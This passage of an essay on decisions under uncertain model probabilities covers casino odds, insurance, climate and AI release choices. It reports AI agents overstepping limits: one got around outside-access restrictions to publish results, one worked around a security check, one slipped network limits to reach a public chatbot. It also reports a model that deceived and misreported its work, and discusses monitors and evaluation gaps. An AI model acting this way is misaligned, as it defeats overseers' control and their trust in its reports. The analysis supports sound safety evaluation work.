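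Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation didn't reproduce the real software closely enough. The researchers showed this by rerunning GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, which should have given the same rates as real use but often didn't. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the software, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

When researchers use the same graders before and after release, any misbehaviour the graders can't detect is missing from both counts, just as comparing climate models with each other doesn't reveal an error they all share. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often depends on the model's reasoning revealing its intent.

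Simulations also cannot reliably reveal rare behaviour. With about 700,000 replies, the researchers could expect to notice a new kind of misbehaviour only if it occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies. A model that writes a billion replies could misbehave in that way almost 29,000 times without exceeding that rate. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

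Outside researchers can't usually see a company's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, look at public collections of chats. In the main study, forecasts based on replies to conversations from WildChat, a public set collected in 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to show roughly which failures are common, at least for OpenAI's chat models.

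### Behaviour that appeared only in long runs

Conversations with an old model show what people asked that model to do, so they are a poor guide to how a model that can do a new kind of work will behave. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that their results would hold after such a change in capabilities.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access to it, the model did things that the existing pre-release tests had not revealed. In one case, its user had told it to share results only inside the company, while the benchmark's instructions called for public submissions. The model got around restrictions on outside access and published the results. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to its problem and worked around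 a security check that had blocked it. Earlier models had stopped when they met such restrictions, but this one often kept trying.

Task length can explain part of the gap between the tests and these incidents. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of taking an unwanted action at each step. A test of 20 steps would show the problem in about 0.2% of runs, but a task of 5,000 steps would show it in about 39%. The second figure may be too low, because it assumes that the chance stays the same at every step, and OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs. A grader who examines each action separately could also miss the problem, since each step may look acceptable when the whole sequence does not.

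OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the incidents, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reviews whole runs and can stop them. It then replayed a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

OpenAI adds that improving the model's results on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. Most benchmarks lack this kind of link between test and outcome, but OpenAI gives no figures for it. Tests built from past incidents also cover only the kinds of failure that someone has already noticed.

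By July 2026, several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. The company doesn't say how many runs this covers, so nobody outside it can calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. It is also expensive to collect many runs that last for days, and after 300 of them without a failure, the upper bound would still be 1 in 100.

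## How to decide when probabilities and scores cannot be taken at face value

A developer whose model has completed 300 long runs without a failure knows only that the failure rate is probably below 1 in 100, and still has to decide whether to release the model. The fruit grower from the first section has a similar problem. Covering the crop costs 1 and a frost would cost 20, so covering is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 5%. Suppose one credible model gives a chance of 0.1%, another gives 9%, and the true chance may be anywhere in between. Philosophers, statisticians and policy analysts have proposed several ways to choose in such cases, and these don't all lead the grower to the same decision.

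### Shorter odds

The Pond Casino went bankrupt because it paid out huge sums on events that the Freshman's model wrongly treated as very unlikely. Frigg and colleagues tentatively suggest that the Freshman offer "sustainable odds", which limit those payouts. They work with the betting quotient, which is the price of a bet that returns £1 if the event happens. An ordinary bookmaker who trusts his model sets the quotient equal to the model's probability p.

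One way to shorten the odds is to set a floor, so that the quotient is either p or the floor, whichever is higher. The other is damping:

quotient = 1 − β(1 − p)

where β is a number between 0 and 1. If β is 1, the quotient is just p, and a smaller β raises every quotient, the low ones most. Suppose the model gives an event a probability of 95%:

| | Event happens | Event does not happen | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
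| Model's probabilities | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 |
| Floor of 0.2 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Damping with β = 0.9 | 0.955 | 0.145 | 1.10 |

Both methods raise the price of the unlikely outcome without lowering the price of the likely one, so the sums exceed one and the quotients are not probabilities.

Frigg and colleagues reran the casino with these odds. Seven of the nine customers had made large gains at the original odds. With a floor of 0.05, two still won money; with a floor of 0.1, one did; and with a floor of 0.2, none did. Damping gave the same results for β of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, though at 0.8 some customers stopped playing because the casino no longer offered bets in their range.

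Protecting the casino with a probability floor gives customers poor odds. With a floor of 0.2, a winning £1 bet never returns more than £5. An insurer using that floor would charge a fifth of a house's value each year to cover a flood expected once in a thousand years. Frigg and colleagues compare their casino to a cooperative insurer that offers its members the highest payouts it can afford, but few people would join on those terms. They also found which floors worked by playing against the pond's true law, which someone with only the model cannot do.

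The standard objection to such odds is the Dutch book, a set of bets on which someone loses money whatever happens. If the Freshman had to buy bets at his own prices as well as sell them, a customer could sell him a £1 bet on the event for 95p and a £1 bet against it for 20p, collecting £1.15 and paying back £1. Frigg and colleagues reply that a casino only sells bets, and a customer who bought both would pay £1.15 to receive £1.

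The philosopher Jon Williamson argued in 2010 that the price at which someone would both buy and sell a bet, if forced to, is still a plausible measure of belief. Hill (2019), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, sees no reason why such a price must exist. Suppose someone knows only that an urn of 100 balls contains at least 10 black balls and at least 20 white. She might pay up to $100,000 for a bet that returns $1 million if the next ball is black, and refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000. Nothing she knows favours any particular price in between.

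That is a good defence of a bookmaker, who can refuse a trade, but the grower can't refuse, because leaving the crop open is already a bet against frost. A grower who has only the model that gives 0.1%, and who treats the quotient as a probability, would leave the crop open with a floor of 4% and cover it with a floor of 6%, so the decision depends on the choice of floor. Frigg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not worked out how their odds should guide decisions.

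### Keeping the whole range

Another proposal is to keep every probability between 0.1% and 9% instead of picking one, which philosophers call an imprecise probability. The most natural rule for it is unanimity, under which the grower prefers one option to another only if it does better on average under every probability in the set. Covering the crop is better only above 5%, so the rule permits both covering it and leaving it open. This accurately reflects what the grower knows, but it doesn't help the grower choose before nightfall.

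*Decision Making under Uncertainty Using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six rules for choosing between options with a set of probabilities. Not all of them would help the grower. E-admissibility, for example, permits any option that is best under at least one probability in the set, so it would permit both of the grower's options.

The maximin rule does decide the case. It compares the worst average result of each option, which is a cost of 1 for covering the crop and 1.8 (9% of 20) for leaving it open, so the grower covers it. The drawback is that the rule uses only the worst end of the range. The grower would cover the crop even if a thousand models gave 0.1% and only one gave 9%. If 0.1% is right, the grower pays 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.02.

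Richard Bradley (2024), in *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, points out that a set containing every defensible model is likely to be wide, and that many of these rules would then make insurance too expensive to sell. In his example, an insurer has three estimates of how large its losses could be. To keep the chance of ruin below 0.2% on all three, it must hold about $10 million. A reinsurer (a company that insures insurers) that trusts one of the lower estimates needs to hold only $8 million.

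A less cautious rule, alpha-maximin, takes a weighted average of each option's worst and best results. With a weight of w on the worst result, leaving the crop open costs

1.8w + 0.02(1 − w)

which is more than 1 if w is above about 55%. Somebody has to choose that weight, and the evidence about frost doesn't determine it. In this problem, a weight of 55% has the same effect as treating the chance of frost as 5%. The grower started with a range to avoid naming a probability, and the weight brings one back.

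Sets of probabilities can also lead people to turn down a guaranteed profit. The philosopher Adam Elga describes two bets offered one after the other. One wins £15 if an event happens and loses £10 if it doesn't, and the other does the reverse. Someone who takes both gains £5 for certain. But if the event's probability may lie anywhere from 10% to 90%, each bet could lose £7.50 on average, so a person who applies maximin to each in turn refuses both. In a reply to Elga, Chandler shows that at least one version of the imprecise approach satisfies a slightly weaker form of Elga's principle, though other versions don't. Seamus Bradley, who defends sets of probabilities in his doctoral thesis, calls his conclusions about using them for climate decisions "largely negative".

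### Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

Hill thinks these rules go wrong by using the same set for every decision. He starts from the idea that people need to be surer of a belief before relying on it for something important. A doctor might put the chance of a disease at two-thirds for each of two patients, even though all the tests support that figure for the first patient and the second patient's tests contradict each other. A Bayesian doctor must recommend the same invasive treatment to both, but Hill thinks it reasonable to be more cautious with the second.

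His confidence approach replaces the single set with several nested ones. The wider the set, the vaguer the claim it expresses and the more confidence the decision maker has in that claim. The decision maker judges the stakes, decides how much confidence they require, and applies a rule such as maximin to the corresponding set.

Suppose a grower's best guess for the chance of frost is 2%. The grower is moderately confident that the chance is between 1% and 4%, but highly confident only that it is between 0.1% and 9%. If losing the crop would be a nuisance, the grower can use the best guess or the 1% to 4% range. Even at 4%, the average cost of leaving the crop uncovered is only 0.8, so the grower doesn't cover it. If losing the crop would mean losing the farm, the grower uses the 0.1% to 9% range and covers the crop.

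Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021), in *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, apply this to hurricane insurance in the United States. One leading modelling firm uses 13 models of how often hurricanes reach land, some of which rest on incompatible theories of the Atlantic's long-term cycles. Insurers usually receive a weighted average of the results, and an insurer who sees only the average cannot tell whether the models nearly agree or differ widely. There are also at most 120 years of usable data on hurricane frequency, which is too short a record to settle which models are best, yet the UK regulator requires insurers to hold enough capital that they would go bust at most once in 200 years.

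Some insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they deal with their doubts by multiplying the average by a number that managers choose ad hoc. To show an alternative, Roussos and colleagues invented ten models and a contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. The insurer must hold $100,000 in capital at a cost of 5% a year, so

minimum price = $5,000 + (probability × $100,000)

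They ranked the models by skill and widened the range by adding one model at a time:

| Basis for the price | Probability used | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Best model only (low confidence) | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average of all ten | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Highest of the best five (medium confidence) | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| Highest of the best nine (high confidence) | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Weighted average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

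Their insurer judges the stakes to be moderately high, which for this company calls for medium confidence, and charges $5,760. That is slightly more than the averaging price and about 10% less than the doubled price. If the insurer sold 20 such contracts and shared the cost of capital among them, its price would be $1,010, the averaging price $970 and the doubled price $1,690.

The example compares prices but doesn't test whether insurers who set prices this way survive more often. The result also depends on where the insurer draws the lines between confidence levels. If medium confidence required seven models instead of five, the price would be $5,830. The ten models differ by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 90 for the grower's models. Even the widest range doesn't account for an error that all ten share, so a high level of confidence means little without evidence beyond the models'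 agreement.

Some scientific reports already grade their claims by confidence, which suits this approach. *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making* (Hill, 2025) quotes the IPCC's 2021 estimates of how much the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. The IPCC had high confidence that the warming is likely to be between 2.5°C and 4°C, but only medium confidence that it is very likely to be below 5°C. Someone designing a dam whose failure would kill thousands could therefore decline to rely on the 5°C limit, while someone choosing air conditioning for an office could accept it.

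### Options that do tolerably well across the range

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed robust decision making for cases in which experts can't agree on probabilities. Analysts test each plan in hundreds or thousands of scenarios, find the conditions in which it fails, and then try to improve it. In the 2000s, they used the method on a southern California water agency's long-term plans, and considered plans that add new supplies if monitoring shows a need.

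The analysts often compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's cost in some scenario and the cost of the best plan for that scenario. If the chance of frost is 0.1%, covering the crop costs 1 and leaving it open costs 0.02 on average, so covering has a regret of 0.98. If the chance is 9%, leaving it open costs 1.80 on average, a regret of 0.80. Minimising the largest regret therefore means leaving the crop open, whereas maximin recommends covering it.

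That answer depends on how the analyst defines the scenarios, even when nothing about the weather changes. If the scenarios are "frost" and "no frost", the largest regret is 1 for covering the crop and 19 for leaving it open, so the grower should cover it.

The method is more useful for finding better options. Suppose the grower could pay 0.4 for sprinklers that reduce the loss from a frost to 5:

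| Option | Average cost at 0.1% | Average cost at 9% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover the crop | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Leave it open | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.95 |
| Use sprinklers | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

The sprinklers never cost more than 0.85 on average and never do much worse than the best alternative, so a grower could choose them without knowing which model is right. But an option like this doesn't always exist, and finding one takes many simulations. Analysts usually generate scenarios by varying the inputs of one model, so a plan that does well in all of them may still fail because of something the model leaves out, like the heron at the fish pond.

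The philosopher Gregor Betz thinks climate scientists should report only which outcomes are possible when they cannot justify probabilities. In a 2009 paper, he argued that they should treat a scenario as possible until they can show that it conflicts with what they know, even if no model has produced it. This approach guards against overconfidence better than the other proposals. A city that followed it would also consider a rise in sea level that every current model leaves out.

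But the grower already knows that a frost is possible. A list of possible outcomes would include frost whether its chance were 0.1% or 9%, so the grower can't use the list to judge whether the chance is above 5%. A grower who prepared for the worst possible outcome would cover the crop even if the chance of frost were one in a billion. A list of possibilities is enough for a user who can make every outcome on it bearable at an acceptable cost, but not for one who has to choose which risks to pay to guard against.

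### Stating the chance that the model fails

Leonard Smith and the economist Nicholas Stern made a more modest proposal in *Uncertainty in science and its role in climate policy* (2011). Scientists could go on giving probabilities based on models if they also stated how likely those probabilities are to be misleading. Unlike the discrepancy term, this figure doesn't require anyone to specify the size or direction of the model's error.

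Suppose a model gives a probability p and there is a chance m that it fails. If nothing is known about what happens when it fails, the overall probability lies between

(1 − m)p and (1 − m)p + m

where the lower end assumes that a failed model means no frost and the upper end assumes a certain frost. This gives the grower four cases:

| Model's probability | Chance that the model fails | Range for the chance of frost | Decision |
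|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% to 2.1% | Leave it open |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% to 10.1% | Undecided |
| 9% | 10% | 8.1% to 18.1% | Cover |
| 9% | 40% | 5.4% to 45.4% | Cover |

The grower can safely act on the low figure only if the chance of failure is below about 5%, but can act on the high figure even if that chance is as high as 44%. An unreliable warning is therefore much more useful than an unreliable reassurance to anyone who should act even when the probability is low.

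This works only if someone can estimate m. Forecasters can count a model's failures in weather-like tasks, but for a climate projection they must rely on judgement. A rough estimate still helps if the range it gives lies entirely on one side of the threshold.

### The Bayesian reply

Bayesians object that all these rules imply the very probabilities they were meant to avoid. A grower who covers the crop acts as if the chance of frost were at least 5%, and one who leaves it open acts as if it were at most 5%. Bayesians would rather state and defend that probability than hide it in a floor, a weight or a level of caution. If the grower thinks the two models are equally likely to be right, the chance of frost is 4.55% and the crop can stay open. If the odds are about 55 to 45 in favour of the model with the higher figure, the crop needs covering.

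The maximin grower doesn't act on one probability consistently. A neighbour with no crop who follows the same rule and uses the same models would refuse a bet that costs 1 and pays 20 if there is a frost, because at worst he would lose 0.98 on average. Yet the bet has the same effect on his wealth as covering the crop has on the grower's. The rule therefore leads the grower to act as if the chance of frost were above 5%, and the neighbour to act as if it were below.

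Defenders of sets can reply that this is deliberate. Covering the crop makes the grower's income certain, while the bet makes the neighbour's uncertain, and a cautious person may treat the two differently. They can also point out that a single choice shows only which side of 5% someone acted on, not that the person had a precise probability in mind or that the evidence supported one.

The Bayesian has a clearer advantage when the grower can learn. If the grower starts by thinking the two models equally likely to be right, then after ten similar nights without a frost, the 9% model has only about a 28% chance of being right, and the chance of frost on the next night falls to about 2.6%. A frost on the first night would instead have raised it to about 8.9%. If the grower refuses to favour either model and includes every weighting of the two from 0% to 100%, updating each weighting still leaves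 the chance of frost anywhere from 0.1% to 9%, however many nights pass. To learn anything, the grower has to rule out the extreme weightings at the start, which is a judgement about the models.

So the Bayesian method is better for planning how to learn, but a range is a useful check on it. When equal weighting gives 4.55% against a threshold of 5%, a slight change in the weights can reverse the decision, which the single number doesn't show. A grower who looked at both the number and the range would know that a few nights of observation, or the price of sprinklers, mattered more than a finer estimate from either model.

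### Deciding whether to release an AI model

AI developers face the same choice with less agreement about the numbers. Freiesleben and Zezulka's decision inference requires someone to weigh the good and bad outcomes of using a score, but no one has published an accepted estimate of how much harm a model would do by breaking into a hospital's computers, or of how likely it is to do so. Developers mostly use rules of thumb that resemble the proposals above.

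One option is to leave a safety margin. A developer decides which level of ability would be dangerous and acts when test results reach some lower level. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, included such a buffer. As with the casino's floor, the developer moves the number in the safe direction without knowing how large the error is. A margin works only if it is larger than the error, and errors can be very large. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed more than twentyfold, and over a quarter of the forecasts in the Anthropic-led study of rare behaviour were off by more than a factor of ten. A wider margin would cover more of these errors, but the developer would then restrict more harmless models.

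A stricter rule is to act whenever testers can't rule the danger out. This is close to maximin, since the worst case that the evidence allows determines the response. Reuters reported on 7 August 2026 that OpenAI could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber ability, and that OpenAI had paused any internal work on the model that didn't meet stronger controls. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in early September OpenAI announced that the model had reached that level, meaning that with the right tools and access it could find new security flaws and work out attacks on secure systems without a person guiding each step.

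The August caution therefore looks justified, but this is one case, and OpenAI made both judgements itself. The rule also needs a standard for ruling out harm, because no number of tests without harm can reduce the upper bound on its probability to zero. Without a defined standard, a developer could restrict every capable model, or stop testing when the result suits it.

Developers can also release a model in stages and monitor it, requiring more evidence before they allow higher-stakes uses, much as Hill's approach does. This makes a climate-like problem more like a weather one, because failures show up soon. The best evidence for staged release comes from OpenAI's long-running model, described in the previous section. Its limited release to staff revealed behaviour that the existing tests had missed.

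A stage without failures justifies less expansion than it seems to. If 1,000 uses produce no failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 in 1,000. At that rate, a next stage of 10,000 uses would produce about 30 failures. That may be acceptable if the failures are rude replies, which a company can apologise for, but not if they release a dangerous design, which nobody can take back. The failure rate could also rise if later users are less careful or more hostile than early ones.

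Monitoring limits damage only if the response is quick. Mint reports that during a training run on 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in its network restrictions and used a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later. An agent that acts every ten seconds could take 900 actions in that time. A system that stopped the run automatically would have been safer, though it would also have interrupted work whenever the alarm was false.

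The most cautious response is not to release the model. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking first. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

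This resembles a robustness rule that Richard Bradley describes, in which an option must reach a required standard under every probability in the set. A release that falls short is unacceptable, whatever its other benefits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become better at completing complex tasks and less likely to give up early. Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its limits and letting it push through obstacles. By withholding the model, OpenAI avoided the unauthorised actions but also gave up the gains in persistence.

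There is little public evidence about whether the decision to withhold the model was right. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but the original report didn't name the evaluations. The coverage gives no failure rates or numerical threshold for release. Since the public never used the model, nobody can compare its test results with its behaviour in use. A developer that withholds every model with bad results never learns how many of them would have behaved well.

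Even so, OpenAI had better grounds for withholding the model on imperfect tests than it would have had for releasing it on equally imperfect ones. Comparing two versions on the same tests is usually more reliable than measuring either one's failure rate. The calculation based on Smith and Stern's proposal also supports treating the two decisions differently. If the tests implied a 9% chance of serious harm and the developer should act at 5%, the warning would justify acting even with a 40% chance that the tests were misleading. A reassuring result of 0.1% from the same tests would not justify a release.
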